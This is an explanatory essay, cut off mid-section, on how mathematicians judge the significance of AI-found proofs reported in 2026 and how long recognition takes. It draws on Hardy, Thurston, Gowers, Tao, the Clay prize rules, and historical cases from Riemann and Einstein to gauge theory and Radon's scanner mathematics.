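# Do AI solutions to open mathematics problems change mathematics and physics, and how long does it take to tell?

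## How mathematicians judge whether a result matters

During 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to prove statements that specialists had worked on for decades. Mathematicians and physicists disagree about how much these results change their fields. Some of the disagreement will end once people have read the proofs and tried to use them. The rest is older than AI, because mathematicians have never settled what makes one correct result matter more than another, and they have often taken decades to judge a particular result.

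### Conjectures, proofs and what a computer can check

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, though many people may believe it. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted starting points to the statement that rules out any exceptions. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which no amount of counting could show. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. If there were a last prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave remainder 1, so none of them would divide it. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by at least one prime, so the list must have been missing one, and there is no last prime.

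Mathematicians often build on a conjecture before anyone has proved it, by proving conditional theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, then that follows". The standard source of such theorems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, it gives the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given point and the number mathematicians predict. A proof would remove the "if" from this theorem and every other theorem that assumes the hypothesis, even if nobody understood the proof.

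An ordinary published proof mixes prose with formulas and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof, written by a person or a machine in a language such as Lean, includes every step, and a program checks each one against the definitions and the rules of logic. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, though he expected usable programs in not too many years.

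Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean's arithmetic on natural numbers, for example, 2 minus 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but an author who forgets them can prove something different from the intended theorem. So experts still have to compare the formal theorem with the intended one, as Yates (2026) pointed out about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, because it involves only the statement and the definitions behind it.

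Even a faithful translation of a problem can miss the question that made people care about it. One of the 2026 results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its proof relied on an external force pushing the fluid, which the official problem allowed. Scientific American judged the problem solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it, with nothing pushing the fluid. TechSpot noted in its report on the same proof that Lean cannot rank results by importance.

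The best-known AI results of 2026 came late in the year. In February, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge within a week. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* still described no single new result as a world-beating breakthrough. On 8 September, mathematicians at the company OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations, a point at which the speed or some other quantity becomes infinite in finite time, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's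 model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted every step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Four questions about one result

Arguments about these results go wrong when people confuse four questions: whether the result is correct, whether people understand why it holds, what it changes inside mathematics, and what it changes outside. A result's significance is how much it changes what others can prove, understand or do, so a correct and very difficult result can still have little significance.

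The four-colour theorem mattered much more by some measures than by others. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about correctness. In his view, people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and the computer hadn't given them that understanding. The proof started a long argument among mathematicians about what counts as a proof, but comparatively few other theorems depend on the result. It also had little practical use for mapmakers, who already had enough colours.

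The answers also arrive at different speeds. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes a lecture on this by Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao thinks mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an overwhelming abundance of them. He distinguished five stages after the initial problem-solving: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and "canonicalization", by which later generations inherit the result in a settled form. AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at verifying them, but the remaining stages still take sustained human effort.

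Tao also warned about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. The number of famous problems solved is clearly at risk of this. It was a fair measure of progress as long as solving such a problem required finding a new way to think about it, and AI companies now have financial reasons to increase the number.

### What counts as good mathematics

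The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the classic account of mathematical importance in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He wrote that a chess problem is genuine but trivial mathematics, while the best mathematics is also "serious", meaning that it connects significant ideas. For Hardy, a significant idea had to have generality and depth. A general idea is used in many kinds of proof and can be extended. The Greek proof that no fraction squared equals 2 is general in this sense, since nearly the same argument works for 3, 5, 11 and many other numbers. To explain depth, Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ideas lower down. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs nothing deeper than divisibility, but estimating how many primes lie below a given large number requires the modern theory of functions. Hardy distinguished depth from difficulty,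 and thought that many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were hard to prove but still superficial.

For contrast, he offered an odd fact from a book of mathematical recreations that anyone can check but that leads to nothing further. Only two four-digit numbers are whole multiples of their own reversals, 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089).

Hardy treated a theorem's consequences as evidence of its seriousness but not as what made it serious, just as Shakespeare was a better poet than Thomas Otway but not because he had more influence on English. This position is defensible, but it leaves anyone judging a new theorem with little to go on except trained taste, and Hardy admitted that recognising a significant idea takes many years of familiarity with such ideas. His own taste was a poor guide to practical use. He thought that neither of his two Greek theorems had any practical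 importance and that relativity and quantum mechanics were almost as useless as number theory, though he allowed that time might change this. Engineers have built encryption on very large primes since the late 1970s.

Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they fill a quota of definitions, theorems and proofs. His best evidence was his own early work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. He proved a string of dramatic theorems about them, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions without the background needed to follow them, and his assumption that colleagues wanted only answers, when they also wanted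 personal understanding and theorems of their own to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he taught the subject as he went and sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

This is Thurston's own recollection, and he had a stake in it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) gives context that people who quote his essay tend to leave out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had written an article against speculative mathematics and had used Thurston's later work as an example of a grand insight with too few hints of its proof. He wrote the essay in his defence. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but complained that he had avoided what they cared about most, which was honest labelling of what an author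 has and has not proved, and a reliable written record. Whoever was right in that quarrel, the story about foliations still shows that correct and important theorems can empty a field if they arrive faster than people can absorb them.

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers distinguished theory builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics, from problem solvers, who want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems. He called this an oversimplification. *Mathematics without Apologies* goes further and says, in a passage quoted in Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders*, that even the most ambitious theory builders aimed everything they built at specific old problems. The division still explains why two competent people can disagree about whether a result is deep. A theory builder calls a theorem deep if it rests on a second substantial theorem,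 which rests on a third. A problem solver's result may have no such chain behind it, and depends instead on general principles that somebody had to discover first, often while proving something small.

Gowers's main example is a bound that Paul Erdős found. Among any six people there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Write R(k) for the smallest size of party that guarantees k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers, so that R(3) is 6. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2), and he did it without constructing any party at all:

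- Take N people and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two know each other.
- A given group of k people contains k(k−1)/2 pairs. The chance that all those pairs come out the same way is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2).
- Multiply by the number of possible groups of k people. This gives the average number of uniform groups in a random party, and when N is 2^(k/2) the average is below 1 (for k of 3 or more).
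- A party cannot contain half a group. If the average is below 1, at least one arrangement has no uniform group at all, so N people were not enough to force one.

For k = 20, then, a party can have 1,024 guests without 20 of them all knowing each other or 20 all being strangers to each other. Gowers remarked that the result is famous because people learned from it to choose at random when careful construction fails, not because it was difficult, had applications or settled a long-standing question. Once they knew the trick, whole classes of problems went from impossible to nearly trivial. For the same reason, he considered improving the upper bound for R(k), which was near 4^k when he wrote, one of the major problems of his subject. Many colleagues saw it as a puzzle, but Gowers expected that solving it would require a major new technique.

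In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao listed 21 kinds of quality rather than choosing a single test. They included solving a major problem, technique, insight, exposition, rigour, beauty, usefulness and depth, and he left the list open. He found no agreed ranking of them, and thought that what a field needs depends on its current condition. One field may need solutions, while another needs a theory to organize its existing results. He added that many of these qualities are hard to measure except in hindsight. He also observed that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds.

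Tao's case study is Szemerédi's theorem. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Klaus Roth proved this for runs of three in 1953. Endre Szemerédi proved the whole conjecture in 1975, with an argument so intricate that few could follow it. One lemma from that argument, a way of approximating any very large network by a simple model, later found many uses that nobody had expected. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg proved the theorem again by translating the problem into the theory of systems that evolve in time. His proof opened a line of research that led to theorems for which nobody had an elementary proof when Tao wrote. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used ideas from this history to show that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length, a question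 that had helped motivate Erdős and Turán's conjecture.

The four accounts disagree about how much a correct proof of a famous conjecture matters if nobody can follow it. Hardy would ask what ideas the theorem connects, and could call it serious on the day it appeared. On Tao's list, the proof immediately counts as problem-solving but may count as nothing else. Gowers would look for a principle that mathematicians can use on other problems, and the proof offers little of that kind until somebody extracts one. Thurston would hardly call the proof progress yet, since he wrote that theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them". *The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) goes further and calls true statements that nobody understands useless. That is too strong, because such a proof also establishes the theorems that had assumed the conjecture, and people can stop looking for a counterexample.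 But neither benefit gives anyone a new method, and in the histories of both Erdős's bound and Szemerédi's theorem, most of the later mathematics came from the method.

### What mathematicians do when they rate a proof

All four writers described their own taste and that of people they knew. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) instead surveyed 255 mathematicians, recruited through American university departments. The participants were 146 doctoral students, 23 postdoctoral researchers and 86 faculty members, and about three quarters of them were in pure mathematics. Each participant thought of one proof they had recently read or refereed and rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together.

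Inglis and Aberdein found four usable groups of words, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. (They set aside a fifth group because hardly anyone applied its words, such as "careless" and "flimsy", to the chosen proof.) The groups were nearly independent of one another. Beauty and simplicity, which mathematicians since Gauss have tended to equate, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.078 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "enlightening", at 0.57.

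"Deep" was firmly grouped with the aesthetic words and had little connection with the words for utility, so a mathematician who calls a proof deep is saying almost nothing about whether it is useful. "General", one of Hardy's two requirements, did not fit strongly into any group. "Fruitful", perhaps the closest of the 80 words to significance, was split about evenly between aesthetics and utility.

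The study is a limited test of whether a result matters. Participants selected themselves, more than half were students, and they rated proofs as written rather than the theorems proved. The factors together accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the ratings, so other qualities on Tao's longer list could explain some of the rest. Each participant also had a different proof in mind, so the results could not show whether two mathematicians would agree about the same one. Inglis and Aberdein tested this in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* by giving a group of mathematicians one specific proof, and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. In a further experiment, reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, they found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to move towards judgements that others have already made. Early praise for a result from several well-known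 mathematicians is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the later ones may be following the earlier ones.

### Why recognition takes years

Learned societies can react within days. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Mathematical Society called it a milestone, in part because of how people and AI had produced the paper together (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). But the society said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". Formal recognition is slow, and much of the delay is deliberate. Journals send papers to specialist referees, who can easily spend a year or more on a long proof. Prize committees usually wait longer, to see what others make of the work.

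The most explicit rules belong to the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation that in 2000 offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute wanted to mark some of the hardest problems of the time and to show the public that in mathematics "the frontier is still open". Its current conditions, which date from September 2018, are set out in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, at conferences, and at other awards. Only then can it decide whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts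 in the area, to examine the solution. The wait is therefore at least two years, with no upper limit. The conditions mostly measure whether other people have worked through the proof and been convinced by it, and none of them concerns what the result changes outside mathematics.

The institute has paid out, or tried to, once. Grigori Perelman posted three preprints online between November 2002 and July 2003 that proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture, a description of all three-dimensional spaces of a certain kind. The Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven prize problems, is a special case. Perelman wrote tersely and never sent the papers to a journal, and several teams spent about three years writing out the details. By 2006 experts had accepted the proof. The institute announced the award in March 2010, more than seven years after the first preprint, and Perelman turned the money down.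 (The present rules allow the institute to relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct.)

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test of how far to trust early opinion. The theorem is that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and the same holds for every higher power. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Thurston, whose essay reached its editors that October, used the case to show how well the social process works, because the experts had quickly come to believe the proof from its high-level ideas, "long before details could be checked". One of those details turned out to be wrong, and Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired the gap in September 1994. The proof appeared in print in 1995. The experts had been right about the theorem and the strategy but wrong about the proof in front of them.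 Jaffe and Quinn's insistence on the written record therefore has more force than Thurston allowed. A complete formal proof would have exposed the gap at once, though nobody could have written one in 1993.

Wiles received the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2016, 21 years after publication. That gap overstates how long mathematicians took to judge his work, because the prize was first awarded in 2003 and number theorists had started using the work long before he received it. Wiles had proved Fermat's theorem by proving part of a much broader conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, and by 2001 Taylor and three colleagues had extended his method to prove the rest.

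## Riemann's geometry and Einstein's theory of gravity, 1854 to 1915

Number theorists put Wiles's method to use within a few years because they already had a conjecture that needed it. Physicists took 61 years to find a use for the geometry that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1854. People often cite this delay to argue that new pure mathematics may one day matter to physics. Whether it supports that argument depends on what caused the delay and what kind of mathematics physicists finally used.

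### What Riemann proposed

Riemann presented *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry* as a lecture to the philosophical faculty at Göttingen. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the time, had asked for it and was in the audience, according to Merz (1906). Riemann wanted to know how much of geometry follows from logic and how much we have to learn by measuring. He started with a collection of points labelled by numbers, two for each point on a surface and three for each point in ordinary space. The labels alone don't give distances, so we also need a rule, now called a metric, that turns a small change in the labels into a small distance ds. To find the length of a path, we add up the small distances along it. On flat paper with square gridlines, the rule is Pythagoras's theorem, ds² = dx² + dy². Riemann let the coefficients in the rule vary from point to point.

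On a sphere of radius R, we can label each point by its angle θ from the north pole and its longitude φ. The metric is then

ds² = R² dθ² + R² sin²θ dφ²

The sine makes steps in longitude shorter near the poles. On Earth, one degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator, where θ is 90°, but about 56 km at 60° north, where θ is 30° and its sine is one half.

The metric's coefficients vary even on flat paper if we label its points by distance and direction from a centre, so varying coefficients don't prove that a space is curved. Riemann counted how many quantities depend on the space and not on the labels. In n dimensions the metric has n(n+1)/2 coefficients, and we can adjust only n of them by choosing new labels. The remaining n(n−1)/2 quantities belong to the space itself. A surface has 3 − 2 = 1 such quantity at each point, the curvature that Gauss had already studied.

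Someone who never leaves a surface can still measure its curvature by drawing a triangle whose sides are the shortest paths between its corners. On a flat surface the angles add up to 180°. On a curved one, the excess over 180°, divided by the area of a small triangle, gives the curvature. On a sphere this works for triangles of any size. Walk from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole:

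- All three angles are right angles, so they add up to 270°. The excess is 90°, or π/2 in radians.
- The triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, so its area is 4πR²/8 = πR²/2.
- Dividing the excess by the area gives a curvature of 1/R².

Measuring the excess in a small triangle takes much better instruments. On the Earth, the angles of a triangle of 10,000 square kilometres add up to only about 51 arcseconds more than 180°, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. If we roll a sheet of paper into a cylinder, the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180°, because bending the paper without stretching it changes no lengths. Riemann therefore counted a cylinder as equivalent to a plane.

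Riemann thought that only experience could show which metric physical space has. He suggested looking for the reason behind it in "binding forces" that act on space, but stopped there because the question belonged to physics. He had no law connecting curvature to anything physical, so he did not predict Einstein's theory. He also expected any departure from Euclid to matter at extremely small distances and called questions about the infinitely large useless for explaining nature, whereas Einstein's theory had its first success on the scale of a planet's orbit.

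### Why it took 61 years

Hardly anyone could read the lecture for the first 14 years, until Richard Dedekind published it in 1868, after Riemann's death. In 1870 the English mathematician William Clifford suggested to the Cambridge Philosophical Society that the motion of matter might really be a change in the curvature of space, but he offered no testable equation.

Mathematicians also lacked a practical way to calculate. Two people who label the points of the same space differently will write down different metrics, so it is hard to tell whether two metrics describe the same space. Ordinary calculus doesn't help much, because it mixes changes in a quantity with changes in the labels. In 1869 Elwin Christoffel worked out how to compare metrics and how to correct a derivative for the labels. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita developed this into a complete system, the "absolute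 differential calculus", and published a long account of it in 1901. It deals with what we now call tensors, arrays of numbers that follow a fixed rule when the labels change. If an equation between two tensors is true with one set of labels, it is true with all of them.

Physicists still had no question that needed this calculus. Astronomers, however, could not fully explain the motion of Mercury, whose orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, they could not account for 43 arcseconds of the turning per century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Urbain Le Verrier had drawn attention to the discrepancy in 1859. Nothing about it suggested that space was curved, and astronomers searched for an unseen planet.

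*Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (Sauer, 2013) traces how Albert Einstein's equivalence principle of 1907 led to his use of Riemann's mathematics. Under this principle, someone in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, so whatever happens in an accelerating box should also happen under gravity. A ray of light crossing an accelerating box follows a bent path relative to the walls, so gravity should bend light too. Einstein did not return to the idea until 1911, when he concluded that the speed of light must depend on gravity. By early 1912 he was using a metric for space and time together, ds² = dx² + dy² + dz² − c² dt², in which c varied from place to place. Rotating coordinates add mixed terms such as dx dt, and this may have led him to let gravity change all ten coefficients of the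 metric. He noticed that this resembled Gauss's theory of surfaces, which he remembered from a student course.

He now needed equations for those ten coefficients, and the equations had to hold however anyone labelled space and time. He didn't know how to find them. In the summer of 1912 he moved to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann was a professor of geometry. Another classmate later recalled Einstein saying, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!" That October Einstein wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that in his ignorance he had considered the subtler parts of mathematics "pure luxury".

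Grossmann found the papers by Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita and had to adapt them. Sauer credits him with recognising that Einstein's metric was a tensor and with introducing a mixed type of tensor that the 1901 paper did not cover. He may also have rediscovered the Ricci tensor, which summarises the curvature at each point. Ricci had published it in 1904, but it is not in the 1901 paper.

Einstein and Grossmann had the right mathematics but chose the wrong equations. In the winter of 1912–13 they tried the Ricci tensor, but could not see how to recover Newton's law from it when gravity is weak. Einstein's notebook shows that he effectively wrote down the weak-gravity form of the correct equations, then gave them up because they clashed with other things he expected of the theory. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a theory known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"), whose field equations held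 only for some choices of coordinates. When Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested it on Mercury, it accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds (Janssen and Renn, 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*).

Einstein abandoned the *Entwurf* equations in the autumn of 1915 and published four papers that November. On 4 November he went back to a candidate from the old notebook, according to *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012). On 18 November he announced that the new theory gave all 43 arcseconds. He could work this out so quickly because he reused his calculation with Besso almost unchanged, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) points out. On 25 November he presented the final field equations, which in modern notation are

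R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes curvature. It contains the metric g_μν, the Ricci tensor R_μν and a single number R calculated from them. The right side describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, and Newton's gravitational constant G sets the strength of their effect on curvature. The equations predict that a planet's elliptical orbit turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1−e²)) radians per orbit, where M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the long axis of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. This formula has no adjustable numbers, and for Mercury it gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century over 415 orbits.

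Physicists had no finished tool to use for the first 47 of the 61 years, until 1901. It then went unused in physics for about 11 years, until Einstein had a reason to look for it, and he and Grossmann needed roughly three more to use it correctly. Einstein's theory found practical use much later, in the Global Positioning System, whose first satellite was launched in 1978. The system's positions would drift by kilometres a day without corrections that come mostly from the theory.

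### Is mathematics unreasonably effective?

The physicist Eugene Wigner saw a general puzzle in cases like this. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) argued that mathematicians choose most of their advanced concepts for the clever and beautiful arguments they allow, so it is surprising that these concepts describe nature, often very accurately. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens door after door with the first or second key he tries.

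Wigner's main examples were Newton's law of gravity, quantum mechanics and a small shift in the energy levels of hydrogen. Newton could check his law only to about 4%, but it proved accurate to within a ten-thousandth of a percent. Quantum mechanics was built on matrices, which mathematicians had studied long before, and on rules that made no sense for helium, but it gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million. Wigner mentioned Riemann's geometry only in passing, as the mathematics of relativity, which nobody had managed to combine with quantum theory.

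Other writers have made Riemann and Einstein a standard example, and the story has changed in the retelling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics* describes Grossmann as introducing Einstein to non-Euclidean geometries, and presents it as strange that curiosity about Euclid's parallel postulate helped people understand the universe. Grossmann was an expert on those geometries, but he mainly gave Einstein a calculus for arbitrary metrics. In his part of the 1913 paper, he deliberately avoided geometrical tools because he thought they did little to make the calculus clearer.

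The Mercury result is good evidence for part of Wigner's argument, because Einstein had not built the 43 arcseconds into his equations. He did know the figure in advance, however, and had already given up a theory that missed it. The earlier theory used the same calculus and the same kind of metric, but it accounted for less than half of the discrepancy. Riemann's geometry could express both the wrong theory and the right one, so Einstein needed physical arguments and a measurement to choose between them.

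In *Reasonably effective* (2006), a reply to Wigner, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared some of the success of mathematics to drawing a bull's-eye around the place where an arrow has landed. Physicists prefer phenomena that mathematics can handle, and he admitted doing so himself. The record is much less impressive if we choose the targets first. His examples were turbulence, friction and protein folding, which are common and important but were largely beyond mathematics when he wrote. (AI systems now predict the folded shapes of most proteins, but they learned to do it from data, not from a mathematical law.) Wilczek thought selection was only part of the answer, since a search for beautiful laws can succeed only if such laws exist. He attributed the rest to the laws being the same at all times and places, and to complicated behaviour building up from simple interactions between neighbours.

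Choosing which mathematics to remember creates a similar bias. Wigner himself granted that physicists use only a fraction of all mathematical concepts. We tell the story of Riemann's lecture because Einstein needed it, and we rarely hear about ideas from the 1850s that no physicist ever used. We therefore can't infer from one success after 61 years how likely a new theorem is to become useful, or how long that will take. To estimate either, we would need to follow many results, including those that were never used.

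The mathematician Vladik Kreinovich doubts that the mathematics was ready in advance. Kreinovich (2013), in a mailing-list post titled *Unreasonable effectiveness*, pointed out that nineteenth-century Riemannian spaces allowed only ordinary distances. Riemann did assume that ds² is always positive, while the minus sign in Einstein's metric can make it zero or negative. Kreinovich concluded that the mathematics behind general relativity was invented specifically to describe physics. He is right that physicists had to change what they borrowed, but his conclusion goes too far, since Ricci and Levi-Civita had finished their calculus before Einstein thought of the equivalence principle.

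### A concept and a calculus

The case is also a poor guide to what happens after somebody proves a famous conjecture, because Riemann's lecture did not settle a well-known open question. It introduced the concept of a space whose metric can vary from point to point. Others then built a method of calculation around that concept, and Einstein used both.

Einstein had to learn the existing mathematics before he could use it in a theory of gravity. In a passage quoted in *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), he wrote that Grossmann searched the literature and found that the mathematical problem "was already solved by Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita". The problem he meant was how to write equations that hold for every choice of labels, and the solution was a set of general rules. If someone had told him only that such equations existed, with a proof he could not follow, he would have been no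 closer to a theory of gravity.

The same applies to the AI proofs of 2026. Learning that an old conjecture is true gives physicists little to work with, particularly if they had already assumed it.

### Fibre bundles and gauge theory

In a later case, physicists and mathematicians developed the same structure separately and noticed only afterwards. The physicists' version is gauge theory, in which we can choose a convention independently at every point of space and time without changing anything we can measure. A field specifies how the conventions at neighbouring points compare. Electromagnetism is a gauge theory, and in 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills extended the idea to more complicated conventions.

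Mathematicians had been developing the theory of fibre bundles since the late 1940s. A fibre bundle is a space with a copy of another space, the fibre, attached at each point. Yang (1977), in *Magnetic Monopoles, Fiber Bundles, and Gauge Fields*, explained the idea with a plain paper loop and a Möbius strip, which is a loop with a half twist. Short pieces of the two look the same, and the loops differ only in how the pieces join up. A rule for moving from one fibre to the next is called a connection. Its curvature measures how much something changes when we carry it around a small closed loop, as a direction does when carried around the triangle on a sphere.

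The physicist Elihu Lubkin recognised in the early 1960s that gauge theory matched the mathematical theory of fibre bundles, but other physicists did not follow this up, according to *Quantum Field Theory and Differential Geometry* (2008). Around 1970 Yang began comparing formulas with James Simons, who chaired the mathematics department at his university. According to *Geometry and Physics* (2018), Simons recommended Norman Steenrod's 1951 textbook on fibre bundles, which Yang found hard to read. In 1975 Yang and Tai Tsun Wu published a dictionary between the two subjects, which matched the physicists' gauge potential to the mathematicians' connection and field strength to the connection's curvature. In the version Yang printed two years later, the mathematical entry for an electric source was just a question mark.

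The dictionary helped at once with a puzzle about magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. No single potential describes the field all the way around a monopole without breaking down somewhere. Wu and Yang used two overlapping potentials, joined like the pieces of a twisted loop. An electron's wave has to return to its starting value after going around the equator, which requires the product of the electric and magnetic charges to be a whole number of basic units. Paul Dirac had found the same rule in 1931. In the language of fibre bundles, the whole number is the number of twists.

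Mathematicians gained a new subject. In *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang* (Poo and Chao, 2019), Yang recalled that he gave a copy of the paper to the mathematician Isadore Singer in 1976, and that Singer later took it to Michael Atiyah in Oxford. Atiyah and others there began working on gauge fields, which led to years of collaboration with physicists. Both theories had existed for about 20 years by then, but physicists had been using theirs without needing the other, and the main thing missing was people who could understand both.

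The match is still not fully settled. Textbooks describe gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, with complex numbers, while the connection that should correspond to them allows only real ones. *Ceci n'est pas un gluon* (Bhalla-Ladd, March and Weatherall, 2026) shows that the two descriptions can be reconciled, but only by deciding which of two mathematical objects a "gauge field" is, a choice that makes no difference for many practical purposes.

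Yang found the match astonishing. He told Shiing-Shen Chern, one of the founders of fibre bundle theory, that mathematicians had "dreamed up these concepts out of nowhere". Chern protested that the concepts were "natural and real". The history of the two subjects partly explains the match, because both owed a great deal to Einstein's theory of 1915. It prompted Hermann Weyl to invent the first gauge theory in 1918, and geometers such as Élie Cartan to study connections, which later became part of fibre bundle theory. But this common origin does not explain why the nuclear forces follow a gauge theory.

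## Radon's formula and the medical scanner, 1917 to 1971

The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon published the mathematics behind medical scanners in 1917, but researchers in statistics, radio astronomy and medical physics worked it out again without knowing about his paper. The engineer who built the first scanner for patients had not heard of Radon either. None of them had a colleague who could tell them what to read, as a mathematician at Yang's university did when Yang learned about fibre bundles.

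### What Radon proved

An ordinary X-ray photograph shows everything in the beam's path at once, so a rib can hide a tumour behind it. A computed tomography (CT) scanner instead sends thin beams through one slice of the body from many directions and calculates a picture of that slice. Tissue weakens each beam by absorbing part of it. If one layer lets half the beam through and the next layer does the same, a quarter comes out. The fractions multiply, so their logarithms add. For a beam that enters with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I,

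ln(I₀/I) = ∫ f ds

where f is how strongly the tissue absorbs at each point, and the integral adds this up along the beam's path. The scanner measures one total for each line, but the doctor needs f at each point.

A grid of four cells shows why two directions are not enough:

| | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Row sums | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
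| Column sums | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Diagonal sum, from top left | 5 | 7 |

The two grids have the same row and column sums, but their diagonals add up to different numbers. If the top-left cell is a, the row and column sums force the other cells to be 3 − a, 4 − a and 3 + a, so the diagonal adds up to 2a + 3. A diagonal sum of 5 means that a is 1, and a sum of 7 means that a is 2.

A finer grid has more unknown cells and needs more directions. Radon dealt with the limiting case, in which we know a function's integral along every line in the plane. He proved that these integrals determine the function at every point, provided it is reasonably smooth and fades quickly enough far away. Mathematicians now call the step from a function to its line integrals the Radon transform. Radon also gave a formula for reversing it. To find f at a point P:

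- Take all the lines at distance q from P and average the integrals along them. Call this average F(q).
- Repeat this for every distance q.
- Calculate f(P) = −(1/π) ∫₀^∞ F′(q)/q dq, where F′(q) is the rate at which the average changes as q grows.

We can test the formula at the centre of a disc of radius R, with f equal to 1 inside the disc and 0 outside. Every line at distance q < R from the centre crosses the disc along a chord of length 2√(R² − q²), so F(q) equals that length. Its rate of change is −2q/√(R² − q²). The q cancels, and the formula becomes (2/π) ∫₀^R dq/√(R² − q²). The integral is π/2 for a disc of any size, so the formula gives f(P) = 1, the correct value.

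A real scanner measures a limited number of lines, each with some error. For any finite set of directions, different pictures can have all the same sums, as the two grids did. Small errors do the most harm near P, where the formula divides by a small q. Radon's theorem showed that the problem had a solution, but engineers still needed a method that worked with missing and inexact measurements.

### The people who solved it again

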